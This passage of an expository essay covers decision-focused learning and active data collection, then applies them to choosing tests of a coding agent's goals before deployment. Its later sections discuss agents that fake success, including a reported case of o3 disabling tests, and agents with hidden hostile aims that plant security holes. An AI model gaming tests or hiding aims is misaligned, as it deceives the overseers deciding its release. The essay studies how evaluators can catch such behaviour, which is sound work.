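|---|---|---|---|
| 8x − 10.7 (best fit) | 22.8 | 3.33 | 0.21 minutes |
| 8x − 16 | 51.2 | 4 | 0 |

The best-fitting line has to be roughly right everywhere, including at 0 and 8, where the choice of route is obvious, so it runs too high in the middle. The planner therefore avoids the second route when conditions are between 3.33 and 4, and wastes up to five minutes. Lowering the whole line by 5.3 minutes more than doubles the squared error but makes the planner switch routes at the right point. Collecting more data will not move the best-fitting line to this lower position.

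A flexible model can also make plain prediction the better choice. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid of roads whose costs followed a fifth-degree polynomial in five features. They trained models on 50 to 1,000 cases and repeated the experiment 50 times. When the model had the correct polynomial terms, plain prediction beat SPO+, the convex stand-in for the decision loss. With a straight-line model, SPO+ did better, although its routes could still be poor. With a flexible model that could approximate the true curve, plain prediction again beat SPO+ and did almost as well as with the correct terms.

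This suggests improving the model before giving up on accuracy, but a flexible model isn't always enough, as Elmachtoub and Grigas found with their random forest. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a training method matched to cautious decisions, which allow for errors in the predicted costs. In a transport problem, the method's losses rose less sharply than those of other methods as the true costs became less linear. It performed about as well as ordinary SPO+ combined with cautious decisions when the costs were linear, and more visibly better when they weren't, even though SPO+ predicted the costs more accurately.

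### Models that are slightly wrong

Nearly every model is wrong to some extent, so a theory in which the ranking of the methods flips at the slightest error is of little use to a planner. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) covers the cases between a correct model and a badly wrong one. It splits the loss into a part that remains however much data there is, a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a part that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size.

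Decision-focused training is at least as good as plain prediction on the first two parts, which they call a "double benefit". Its 1/√n part is zero because it minimizes the average loss, and near the minimum small errors in the parameters barely change that loss. Plain prediction with a wrong model usually ends up on a slope, as the best-fitting line did above, so a small error changes the loss more. But when the model is nearly right, plain prediction does better on the 1/n part and can make very large losses less likely.

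Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, compared the size of the model's error with the noise from having limited data, which shrinks like 1/√n for n data points. If the model's error is much smaller than the noise, plain prediction is best and the model-free method is worst. If it is much larger, the model-free method is best and plain prediction is worst. When the two are similar, plain prediction has the most bias and the least variance, the model-free method has the least bias and the most variance, and decision-focused training is between them on both. In simulations of a shop with several products, where unsold stock cost five times as much as unmet demand, decision-focused training had the lowest loss when the model's error and the noise were similar.

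Suppose the shopkeeper's demand follows an exponential distribution with an average of 100 items, so she has many quiet days and a few very busy ones. She wrongly assumes a normal distribution, with the correct standard deviation of 100. Plain prediction then leads her to order about 184 items when 161 would be best, which costs her about 5 a day, or 1% of her costs, however long she keeps records. Decision-focused training converges on 161, but after *n* days its orders still cost her an average of about 400/*n* a day more than the best order would. Allowing for the noise in both methods, plain prediction with the wrong model gives her better orders until she has about two months of records.

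Some errors in a model also do little harm to the decision. Lan and colleagues describe a case where the model is a normal distribution with an unknown average. The true distribution is never normal, but the difference acts almost like a shift in the average. Plain prediction accounts for this shift when it estimates the average, so the remaining bias in the decision is negligible. A planner therefore needs to check whether her model's errors change the decision, which is harder than checking whether the model fits the data.

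### When the planner sees only what she chose

So far the planner has known how every option would have turned out. A delivery company may know only how long each trip took in total, and nothing about the roads its drivers didn't take. *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Hu, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) adapts decision-focused training to such records. The method fits one model to estimate how long other routes would have taken, then uses those estimates to train the model that chooses routes.

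The experiment testing this used the grid with 70 routes and past trips along randomly chosen routes. The figures are averages over 50 repetitions and give decision loss as a percentage of the best achievable expected cost. The "too simple" models leave out two terms of the true formula.

| Method | Model for choosing routes | Model for estimating costs | 400 trips | 1,000 trips | 1,600 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
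| Plain prediction | Correct | – | 3.34 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| SPO+ | Correct | Correct | 2.30 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Plain prediction | Too simple | – | 11.04 | 9.14 | 8.34 |
| SPO+ | Too simple | Correct | 2.81 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| SPO+ | Too simple | Too simple | 9.90 | 8.34 | 7.41 |

Here SPO+ did better even with correct models, so the advantage of plain prediction in the earlier theory does not hold for every kind of data. When the route model was too simple, SPO+ cut the loss from 8.34% to 0.54%, but only if the model that estimated the costs was correct. When both models were too simple, almost all of the benefit disappeared because training targeted the wrong costs.

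### What carries over to goal inference

An evaluator who infers a system's goal is also fitting a model, which consists of a list of goal hypotheses and an account of how a system with each goal would behave. The model is well-specified if one of the hypotheses is true and the account of behaviour is right. None of these theorems is about goals, so they can guide the evaluator only by analogy.

The evaluator's model is probably too simple. Language models take on different roles, and their beliefs are uncertain, so "it wants this and pursues it competently" is at best a rough summary. The model that kept picking up a useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grid fits neither "it wants to reach the goal square" nor "it wants keys" very well. If the evaluator looks for the hypothesis that best explains all her transcripts, thousands of routine conversations will largely determine the answer,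 much as the travel times at 0 and 8 pulled the straight line out of place. That hypothesis could still be wrong about the few situations that matter for release. She would then do better to judge hypotheses by how well they predict behaviour in those situations.

If a system has a stable goal, that goal should also affect what it does in harmless situations. In Brown and Young's mazes, an agent's choices between some pairs of objects predicted most of its choices between others, so someone interested in only one pair would still lose most of the evidence by ignoring the others. Evidence from other situations matters more when the ones that determine whether to release the system are rare or hard to stage.

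For present-day language models, the first case seems stronger. The hypotheses are crude and transcripts are easy to produce, so bias is probably a bigger problem than noise. If tests were hard to run and the evaluator had only a handful, noise could dominate, and a crude hypothesis fitted to all the evidence might serve her better. Like the delivery company, she sees only the outcome of the option she chose and has to estimate the outcomes of the others. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that a focus on the decision will gain her little if those estimates are badly wrong. Such a focus also can't add a dangerous goal that is missing from her list.

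She can choose tests for their bearing on the decision and still update her beliefs on everything she observes, including behaviour in harmless situations. If her hypotheses are sound, this avoids the waste that slows decision-focused training. If they are too simple, routine behaviour can still mislead her, so she should separately check how well the leading hypothesis predicts the cases that the release decision depends on.

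## How can data collection be aimed at cases near the decision boundary?

The decision can also guide which data a planner collects. In the straight-line example, the planner used data on all conditions from 0 to 8 and switched routes at 3.33 instead of 4. Suppose she records travel times only when conditions are between 3 and 5. The best-fitting line is then 8*x* − 15.7, which moves the switch to 3.96 and cuts her average loss from 0.21 minutes to about 0.001. The new line predicts a negative travel time at *x* = 0, but she would still correctly take the second route there.

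She gets this improvement with ordinary squared error, by changing only where she collects data. But she has to know roughly where the decision boundary is to collect data near it, so practical methods search for the boundary while collecting data.

Active learning methods choose which cases to label. A label is the observation that reveals the unknown quantity for one case. These methods matter most when labels are expensive. For example, a retailer who sets personalized prices may already have some information about every customer, but she has to pay for a survey to learn what a customer would buy at each price.

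### The margin and the stopping rule

Liu, Grigas and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization*, base their choice of labels on the margin, which is how far a prediction can move before the decision changes. For linear problems, the margin has an exact formula:

margin(ĉ) = min over the other corners wⱼ of [ĉ·(wⱼ − w\*(ĉ)) / ‖wⱼ − w\*(ĉ)‖]

The numerator is how much more the rival decision *wⱼ* would cost if the prediction were right. Dividing by the denominator, the length of the difference between the two decisions, converts this cost gap into a distance.

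Suppose there are two routes with predicted costs of (1, 0.3). The costs differ by 0.7, and the two possible decisions, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are √2 apart, so the margin is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. For predicted costs of (1, 1.05), the margin is only about 0.035.

With more routes, the nearest border may not be the one with the second-cheapest route. On the grid with 70 routes, a detour around one block changes four stretches of road, so the distance to its border is the cost gap divided by √4. A route that shares no roads with the cheapest one changes 16 stretches, so its cost gap is divided by √16. If the detour costs 1 more than the cheapest route and the separate route costs 1.6 more, the distances are 0.5 and 0.4. The separate route's border is closer because small errors on many roads can add up.

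The planner also needs an uncertainty radius, a distance from the prediction within which the true average cost vector very probably lies. Liu's tutorial gives the stopping rule:

if uncertainty radius < margin, stop collecting data on this case

When every plausible cost vector is in the same decision region as the prediction, more data would make the prediction more accurate but could not change the decision.

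The radius typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. If it equals 1/√*n* and the predictions don't change, the planner can stop after 5 observations when the prediction is (1, 0.3), but needs just over 800 when it is (1, 1.05).

That second number shows a weakness in the rule. If the predicted costs are right, the wrong route adds only 0.05 to the cost of each trip, which may not be worth 800 observations to avoid. The value of information accounts for the size of that loss, while the margin measures only how easily the choice could flip. The rule also depends on an accurate radius. If the planner's model is too simple, she may calculate a small radius around the wrong costs and stop collecting data too early.

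A common alternative is uncertainty sampling, which collects data where predictions are most uncertain. Liu describes two kinds of case that a planner could observe and two candidate models that disagree about both. The models' predictions are further apart for the first kind but lead to the same decision, while the smaller gap for the second kind leads to different decisions. Uncertainty sampling would pick the first kind, although only data on the second can help the planner choose.

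Sometimes the planner has to choose all her data in advance. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city planning the cheapest route for a new subway line. Engineers can survey the building costs of any stretch, but each survey takes months, so the city can't wait for one result before ordering the next. The paper proves that a set of measurements is sufficient exactly when it captures, together with what the city already knows, every direction of change in the costs that could change the best route. For instance, if every route that might be cheapest crosses the same bridge, the city doesn't need to survey the bridge.

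### The margin-based algorithm

Liu and colleagues assume that cases arrive one at a time. The retailer sees each customer's features and decides on the spot whether to pay for a survey. In the latest version of the paper, the algorithm has four steps:

1. **Warm-up.** The retailer surveys every customer in an initial group and fits a first model.
2. **Batches.** She handles later customers in batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The model and the rejection threshold stay fixed within a batch.
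3. **Rejection threshold.** For each customer, she predicts the revenue at each price and calculates the margin. She surveys the customer only if the margin is below the threshold.
4. **Update.** At the end of the batch, she fits a new model to that batch's surveys. She permanently discards any model whose average loss is too far above the lowest, and then lowers the threshold.

The threshold falls roughly as m^(−1/4), where *m* is the size of the batch, so it halves when batches become 16 times as large. The allowance for keeping a model falls faster, roughly as m^(−1/2). Surveys from earlier batches affect the new fit only indirectly, by limiting the retailer to the models those surveys did not rule out.

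The update assigns zero loss to customers she didn't survey. This shouldn't affect which model has the lowest total loss, because the threshold is meant to be wide enough that all the surviving models choose the same prices for these customers, and so have the same decision loss on them.

### When aimed collection saves labels

The method saves labels only if most cases are far from a border. Liu and colleagues express this as a soft-margin condition, which is similar to the condition on close calls that Hu and colleagues used to compare training methods:

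P(margin of the best model's prediction ≤ r) ≤ (constant × r)^κ for every r ≥ 0

A larger κ means fewer cases near a border. If κ is below 4 and the retailer trains directly on decision loss, the expected number of labels for *T* customers grows no faster than T^(1−κ/4), up to logarithmic factors.

| κ | Bound on the number of labels | Increase in the bound with 16 times as many cases |
|---|---|---|
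| 0.4 | T^0.9 | 12-fold |
| 1 | T^0.75 | 8-fold |
| 2 | T^0.5 | 4-fold |
| 3 | T^0.25 | 2-fold |
| 4 or more | Logarithmic factors only | Very small |

When many cases lie near a border, κ is close to zero and the retailer may end up surveying almost everyone. She then saves almost nothing, though her decisions should be about as good as if she had surveyed everyone from the start.

The condition concerns average costs, so individual outcomes can be very noisy without violating it. The guarantee also requires that cases keep coming from the same distribution and that the planner know the constraints. Liu and colleagues further assume that any model with a nearly minimal average decision loss makes predictions close to those of a best model in every case. This excludes models that do well on average but are badly wrong about a very rare kind of case. They show that the assumption holds if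 there are finitely many kinds of case, each kind has a single best decision, and the set of models contains the true one.

Training directly on decision loss is usually impractical, for the reasons given earlier. When squared error or SPO+ is used instead, Liu and colleagues also have to assume that the cases near the borders carry enough information about every part of the model. They construct an example in which 99.5% of cases carry little information. To guarantee a very small error, their method needs at most 606,439 labels, while ordinary sampling needs at least 1,996,205. But the guarantee applies only after the method has processed the features of nearly 69 billion cases. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and the method needed far fewer cases in experiments.

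Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the best choice switches at an unknown point between 0 and 1, and each label correctly shows which side of the switch a case is on. A planner can find the switch to within 0.001 with about 10 labels by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. With randomly chosen cases, she would need on the order of 1,000. Noise can destroy this advantage, because labels near the switch may be nearly random. *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (Kääriäinen, 2006) showed that without assumptions about the features and the noise, no method of choosing which cases to label can guarantee a better learning rate than ordinary sampling.

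The older result still allows active learning to reduce the number of labels by a constant factor. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved that for classification, the main term in the number of labels is always smaller with the best active method, by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule. If that rule is wrong 5% of the time, the reduction can be large. But when even the best rule makes errors, halving the excess error (the error above that rule's own) still takes about four times as many labels, whether learning is active or passive.

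### Results for routes and prices

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated problems, giving the aimed and ordinary methods the same number of labels. The ordinary method labelled every case in order until its labels ran out. Two of the problems were grids, with 6 and 70 possible routes. Most cases had a clear best route (97% on the smaller grid and 85% on the larger), and the rest were near borders.

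The table gives average losses over 30 runs, in millionths of a cost unit. The avoidable loss compares the chosen route with the best choice for someone who knew the average costs. The total loss compares it with the route that turned out cheapest, so it includes noise that no method could predict.

| Routes | Training loss | Labels | Avoidable loss, aimed | Avoidable loss, ordinary | Total loss, aimed | Total loss, ordinary |
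|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | SPO+ | 3,000 | 2.3 | 141 | 14.6 | 152 |
| 6 | SPO+ | 5,000 | 1.0 | 109 | 13.0 | 122 |
| 6 | Squared error | 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| 70 | SPO+ | 3,000 | 226 | 419 | 2,483 | 2,684 |
| 70 | SPO+ | 5,000 | 180 | 299 | 2,440 | 2,560 |
| 70 | Squared error | 3,000 | 23 | 53 | 2,281 | 2,308 |

With SPO+ and 3,000 labels, aimed collection reduced the avoidable loss by a factor of 62 on the smaller grid and by nearly half on the larger one. The total loss on the larger grid fell by only 7%, because most of it was noise. All of these losses are tiny. In the easy cases on the larger grid, the best route costs about 15 units, and even the ordinary method lost only a few thousandths of a percent of that.

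The choice of training loss mattered more than the choice of data. On both grids, squared error with ordinary data did better than SPO+ with aimed data. This fits the results on well-specified models, because the linear models here could represent the true average costs. When the planner trained on squared error, aimed data still cut the avoidable loss by more than half on the larger grid and by more than three quarters on the smaller one.

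In the pricing problem, a retailer chose among prices of $60, $80 and $90 for each of three items, with rules that left ten allowed combinations. The model was misspecified because it was linear and the true relationship was exponential. With SPO+, the algorithm surveyed an average of about 1,050 of the 2,247 available customers and lost 0.018 units of revenue per customer, compared with 0.160 for the same number of ordinary surveys. Aiming the surveys did not make up for training on squared error instead of on the decision. With squared error and about 288 surveys, the losses were 3.10 for aimed collection and 2.49 for ordinary collection, a difference well within the variation between runs.

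These settings favoured the method because Liu and colleagues chose the simulated data from a list of candidates by how much aimed collection gained in trial runs, although they used fresh data for the final comparison. Aimed collection kept its advantage on the smaller grid under every change they tried, but on the larger grid the advantage depended on the tuning. When they halved the starting threshold for SPO+, the aimed method's average loss was about 1.7 times the ordinary method's, though ten runs were too few to be sure which was better. Aimed collection also had no clear advantage on the larger grid when they tripled the noise.

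### Comparing directions

Calculating margins can be slow when there are many possible decisions. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*, also object that the margin rule treats all cases near a border alike, even if some are much more informative. Since only the direction of a predicted cost vector affects the decision, their alternative scales every prediction to length 1 and asks how far apart the candidate models still are:

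directional disagreement at x = max over models h₁, h₂ of ‖h₁(x)/‖h₁(x)‖ − h₂(x)/‖h₂(x)‖‖

The invented predictions below show how this differs from ordinary distance. Each pair gives the predicted times for two routes. The last column is the most the planner could lose by following one model if the other were right.

| Morning | First model | Second model | Ordinary distance | Directional disagreement | Possible decision loss |
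|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | (20, 10) | (40, 20) | 22.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy traffic | (10, 9.5) | (9.5, 10) | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Light traffic | (10, 2) | (10, 6) | 4 | 0.34 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling would collect data on snowy mornings, when both models recommend the second route. The directional rule correctly ignores snow, but it scores light traffic higher than heavy traffic, even though the models disagree about the route only in heavy traffic. It removes differences of scale but does not account for where the decision boundaries are. The score in the last column would be ideal, but calculating it requires solving the planner's problem for every model and every case.

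Wan and colleagues' algorithm starts with a fixed pool of possible experiments and a finite set of models. In each round, it does the following:

1. It picks an experiment at random, with probability proportional to the directional disagreement, and observes the costs.
2. It weights the resulting loss by how common that kind of case is in practice, divided by the probability of picking it. This keeps the estimated average loss from being distorted by the choice of experiments.
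3. It discards models whose weighted average loss is too far above the lowest, and makes this test stricter in the next round.

It stops when all the remaining models agree on the direction of the costs in every case.

Without further assumptions, Wan and colleagues prove only that this method is about as good as ordinary sampling, with a decision loss that approaches the minimum at a rate of roughly 1/√n. If they also assume that every suboptimal model is worse than optimal by at least some fixed amount, they can show that the method discards all the suboptimal models after a limited number of experiments, with high probability. A method that chooses experiments and discards models by prediction error may never discard them all. Part of this advantage comes from judging models by their decisions, rather than from choosing better experiments.

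The same was true in their test on heart disease. They used more than 60,000 patient records, divided into 15 types of patient, and counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. Judging five candidate models by decision loss reduced that loss substantially, and choosing patients by directional disagreement brought a moderate further improvement.

The second test was to assign five text tasks, such as summarizing and translating, to four language models, with the strongest model limited to one task. People rated the models' outputs for 50 short texts on a scale of 1 to 5. The directional method with decision loss produced the best assignments. Methods based on squared error predicted the ratings well but did not converge on the best assignment. The test was small, with only 50 texts and five candidate predictors.

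Liu suggests using the same idea to collect preference labels, which are people's judgements of a language model's answers. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Liu recommends prioritising prompts for which plausible reward models disagree about which answer is better, not just about the size of a score. Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a prompt at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 8 and 4. Both give the first answer the higher score, so asking more people about this prompt is unlikely to change which answer the developer prefers. For another prompt, one model scores the answers at 3.1 and 3.0, and the other scores them at 3.0 and 3.1. The models rank these answers differently, so a human judgement could settle the choice.

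Wan and colleagues mention human ratings of prompts as an example of costly data, but their experiment involved assigning tasks, not choosing prompts. The directional score would also need to be adjusted for preferences. Adding 10 points to both answers' scores changes the direction of the vector they form but not which answer is better, so a developer should compare the differences between scores.

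## How does the idea carry over to evaluating an AI system's goals?

A retailer who follows the margin-based algorithm pays for a customer's survey only when the answer could change a price. An evaluator could likewise spend her testing budget on the hypotheses about an AI system's goals that could change the decision whether to deploy it. Nobody appears to have published work that applies decision-focused learning to tests of an AI system's goals, so the comparison below combines existing ideas.

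Some published work comes close to this idea. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should delegate decisions to an AI system whose values she is unsure of. They prove that trusting the system with every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment. For particular kinds of decision, she may do well to delegate even to a clearly misaligned system if it is accurate enough or has options she lacks. However, they study when to delegate, not which tests to run. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe a company that releases a coding assistant only if 1,000 tests turn up no vulnerable code, but they consider only two hypotheses, that the assistant is aligned or that it is misaligned. With more hypotheses and more options, an evaluator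 can also compare tests.

### A coding agent with four possible goals

Suppose a company has built an agent that writes and edits software, and an evaluator has four hypotheses about its goal. The agent may have the intended goal of doing the work its users ask for. It may have that goal plus a harmless quirk, such as rewriting comments in its own style. It may be trying to make its work look successful, which is a different goal whenever a check is easier to fool than to pass. Kovařík and colleagues mention a real incident in which OpenAI's o3 model disabled the tests for a difficult coding task instead of solving it. Or the agent may have a hidden hostile aim and plant security holes in the code it writes.

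The company can release the agent broadly, release it to a small group of closely supervised users, or hold it back. The numbers below are invented, and the payoffs are in points.

| Goal hypothesis | Probability | Broad release | Limited release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 60.5% | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Intended goal plus a harmless quirk | 30% | 98 | 60 | 0 |
| Making work look successful | 9% | −60 | 30 | 0 |
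| Hidden hostile aim | 0.5% | −2,000 | −200 | 0 |
| **Expected payoff** | | **74.5** | **56** | **0** |

Limited release does less good than broad release if the agent is fine and less harm if it isn't. An agent that only tries to look successful is still worth 30 points there, because the supervisors catch most of the faked work. The expected payoff of broad release is:

0.605 × 100 + 0.30 × 98 − 0.09 × 60 − 0.005 × 2,000 = 74.5

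Without any further tests, the evaluator should recommend broad release.

The table lists her probabilities separately from her payoffs. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the same division when it discusses why people might deploy a dangerous system. Their decision depends on their beliefs about whether the system is aligned, and on the harms and benefits they would expect in either case. So people who disagree about a release may disagree only about the probabilities, or only about the payoffs.

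### Beliefs in place of predicted costs

In the routing problem, the planner knew which roads each route used and had to predict what each road would cost. The evaluator has already written down the payoffs, and needs probabilities to weight them. If *p* is her list of four probabilities and *Uₐ* is the list of payoffs for option *a*, then:

expected payoff of a = p·Uₐ = Σᵢ pᵢ × U(a, i)

This sum has the same form as *c·w*, the total cost of a route, with the probabilities in place of the road costs and the payoffs in place of the roads. However, the evaluator wants the largest total, while the planner wanted the smallest.

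There is also a true vector for her to predict, with a 1 for the agent's actual goal and a 0 for each of the other three. Her probabilities are the average of that vector, given what she knows. As with linear costs in routing, her choice depends only on this average, so the four probabilities are all she needs.

| Routing | Evaluating goals |
|---|---|
| True costs of the roads | A 1 for the true goal, a 0 for each of the others |
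| Predicted costs | The evaluator's probabilities |
| Possible routes | Deployment options |
| Label that reveals the costs | Test result |
| Extra cost of the chosen route | Payoff lost by choosing without knowing the goal |

She needs all four probabilities, not just the name of the most likely goal. If the hidden aim had a probability of 2% and the other goals' probabilities shrank in proportion, the intended goal would still be by far the most likely, but the expected payoff would be 43 for broad release and 52 for limited release.

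The decision loss carries over too. If the agent has the intended goal or the quirk, broad release is the best option and the loss is zero. If the agent only wants to look successful, broad release scores −60 and limited release would have scored 30, so the loss is 90. If it has the hidden aim, the loss is 2,000. The expected loss is therefore 0.09 × 90 + 0.005 × 2,000, or 18.1 points. By a result in Liu's tutorial about the loss from acting on averages, this equals the value of learning the true goal before choosing, so no test of the agent's goals can be worth more than 18.1 points for this decision.

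### Three perfect tests

Suppose the evaluator can run one of three tests, each of which shows without error whether the agent has a particular goal. Test A checks for the quirk, Test B for the hidden aim, and Test C for the goal of looking successful.

| Test | Detects | Chance of a positive result | Choice after a positive result | Choice after a negative result | Information | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
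| A | Harmless quirk | 30% | Broad release | Broad release | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| B | Hidden hostile aim | 0.5% | No release | Broad release | 0.045 bits | 10 |
| C | Making work look successful | 9% | Limited release | Broad release | 0.44 bits | 8.1 |

If Test A finds the quirk, broad release has a payoff of 98 and limited release 60. If it finds no quirk, the probabilities of the other three goals all rise, and broad release has an expected payoff of 64, against 54 for limited release. The evaluator recommends broad release either way, so the test's value of information (the expected gain from choosing after the result instead of before it) is zero.

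Test B is negative for 995 agents in 1,000, and the evaluator then recommends broad release, as she would have done anyway. For the other five, she recommends no release and avoids a loss of 2,000 points each time, so the test is worth 0.005 × 2,000, or 10 points. Test C is positive for 90 agents in 1,000. Switching to limited release gains 90 points each time, so the test is worth 0.09 × 90, or 8.1 points.

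The value of each of these tests is the probability that the system has the goal, multiplied by the decision loss the goal would cause under the current choice. This shortcut works because a negative result never changes her recommendation. If it could, she would have to add the gain from that change.

Real tests make mistakes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current assessments of how models tend to behave as unreliable. Suppose Test B still catches every hidden aim but also raises a false alarm for 5% of agents without one. Of 1,000 agents, 5 with the hidden aim and about 50 without it set off the alarm, so an agent that sets it off has a 9% chance of having the hidden aim. After an alarm, the expected payoff is −105 for broad release and 34 for limited release, so she recommends limited release. She recommends broad release otherwise, and the test is worth 7.6 points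 instead of 10. The test would lose all its value at a false-alarm rate of about 33%, because she would then recommend broad release even after an alarm. A missed case lowers the test's value more than a false alarm does. A test with no false alarms that caught only half of the hidden aims would be worth 5 points.

Many evaluators would object to giving anyone an agent with a 9% chance of a hostile aim. For them, −200 would be the wrong payoff for a limited release that goes wrong. If they set it below −570, withholding the agent would be the best choice after an alarm. The calculation is useful here mostly because it helps them find which number they disagree with.

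Analysts call the 10 points the expected value of perfect information and the 7.6 points the expected value of imperfect information. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) defines both and subtracts a measurement's cost from its expected value to decide whether to make it. If the version of Test B with false alarms took 8 points' worth of staff time, the evaluator should skip it.

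### Information gained and decision value

Test A provides about 19 times as much information as the perfect Test B, measured in bits. The bits count how much a test is expected to reduce the evaluator's uncertainty about the goal. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the use of this measure for choosing experiments to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956. It is the entropy of her beliefs before the test minus their expected entropy afterwards, where entropy is:

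H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For a perfect test of a goal with probability *q*, the gain is −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *q* is 50% and the evaluator has no idea what the result will be. The gain is close to that for a quirk with a probability of 30%, but far lower for a hidden aim with a probability of 0.5%, because she is almost certain the result will be negative. The formula doesn't include the payoffs, so Test B would score just as low if the hidden aim could destroy the company.

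Lindley recommended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions, as *Active Inference with People* (2026) points out. Other statisticians design experiments around the decision directly. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) scores an experiment by how much it raises the expected payoff of the best decision, the quantity in the last column of the table. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) shows how to derive a rule for collecting data from any loss the user cares about. *Action-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) trains a policy for choosing experiments together with a policy for acting on the results.

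Both ways of scoring a test measure how much it reduces uncertainty. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, explain that the expected loss of the best available action is a measure of uncertainty, since no experiment can raise it on average. For the evaluator, this loss is 18.1 points before any test. Test B reduces it to 8.1, Test C reduces it to 10, and Test A leaves it unchanged. Entropy in bits is the same kind of measure for someone with a different task. She has to state a probability for each goal and is scored on the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one, so Test A would help her a great deal.

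An evaluator can rank two tests without knowing the payoffs if adding noise to the results of one could reproduce the results of the other. By Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, this is exactly when the first test is at least as good as the second for every prior and every set of payoffs. A test that identified the agent's goal exactly would therefore be at least as good as A, B or C, and the perfect Test B is at least as good as the version with false alarms. But adding noise can't turn a test for quirks into a test for hidden aims, or the reverse, so an evaluator can't rank A against B until she specifies what she has to decide.

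False alarms also affect the two scores differently, cutting the information from Test B by more than half, from 0.045 to 0.021 bits, but its value by only about a quarter. All of the lost information comes from alarms, which no longer show for certain whether the agent has the hidden aim. The evaluator can still respond well without knowing, because limited release saves 1,800 of the 2,000 points she would lose by releasing a hostile agent broadly. If the alarm is false, she loses only the difference between a broad and a limited release of an agent without the hidden aim.

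The evaluator might still run Test A for the company's engineers. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of testing a coding agent on one debugging task, which can help developers fix a weakness in the agent even if it doesn't affect the launch. But she should not spend time on Test A that she needs for Test B.

### Where the decision boundary lies

The evaluator's decision regions are sets of beliefs, and the border between broad and limited release is the set of beliefs that give both the same expected payoff. Subtracting one column of the payoff table from the other gives the lead of broad release:

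lead = 40 × P(intended) + 38 × P(quirk) − 90 × P(look successful) − 1,800 × P(hidden aim)

The lead is now 18.5 points, and the recommendation changes when it reaches zero. How much a probability must change to reach that point depends on which goal it belongs to. In the table below, one goal's probability changes at a time, and the probabilities of the other three stay in the same proportion to one another.

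| Goal hypothesis | Probability now | Limited release becomes best at |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden hostile aim | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Making work look successful | 9% | 24.5% |
| Harmless quirk | 30% | Never |

Raising the probability of the hidden aim by one percentage point is enough to change the recommendation. For the goal of looking successful, it would take an increase of more than 15 points. Broad release remains the best option whatever the probability of the quirk.

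"Near the decision boundary" describes the evaluator's beliefs, in which a small probability of something terrible comes fairly close to outweighing a large probability of something good. It doesn't mean that the goals themselves are borderline between safe and dangerous. The hidden aim is clearly dangerous, and if the evaluator knew that the agent had it, she would hold the agent back without hesitation. Now suppose the agent had a fifth possible goal, for which broad and limited release both scored 60. That goal would be borderline, but discovering it would gain her nothing, because either option would be equally good.

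An extreme goal can therefore be the most important one to test for, even when it is very unlikely. It still has to be likely enough for the potential loss to matter. If the hidden aim's probability were below about 0.4%, Test C would be worth more than Test B, and at one in 100,000, Test B would be worth only 0.02 points.

Test A's value is also zero only under the evaluator's present beliefs. If she gave the hidden aim a probability of 1% instead of 0.5%, broad release would still be better by 9.4 points before any test. But a negative result from Test A would rule out one of the two harmless explanations of the agent's behaviour, which would raise the probabilities of both harmful ones enough to make limited release better. The test would then be worth 2 points. An evaluator could miss this if she permanently dropped a harmless hypothesis from her plans because testing it was once worth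 nothing.

### Where the correspondence fails

A planner in operations research usually has thousands of past cases with known costs, so she can calculate the decision loss and train a model to reduce it. An evaluator can observe an agent's behavior but never its goal. Finding a planted security hole would give her strong evidence of a hostile aim, but she would also expect to find none for a year if the agent were waiting for a better opportunity. She therefore can't calculate the decision loss of her earlier recommendations and has nothing to train on. Decision-focused *learning* in the strict sense doesn't transfer to this problem, but she can still use decision regions and choose observations by whether they could move her belief from one region to another.

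Researchers can get around the missing labels by training models to have behaviours they choose. For a benchmark called AuditBench, the AI company Anthropic trained 56 language models to each show one of 14 hidden behaviours, so the right answer is known for every model. One could specify how good or bad it would be to release a model with each behaviour, then score an auditing method by the release decisions it leads to rather than by how many behaviours it identifies. That would be a sensible experiment, but a behaviour trained in on purpose may be easier or harder to find than a goal that arose by accident.

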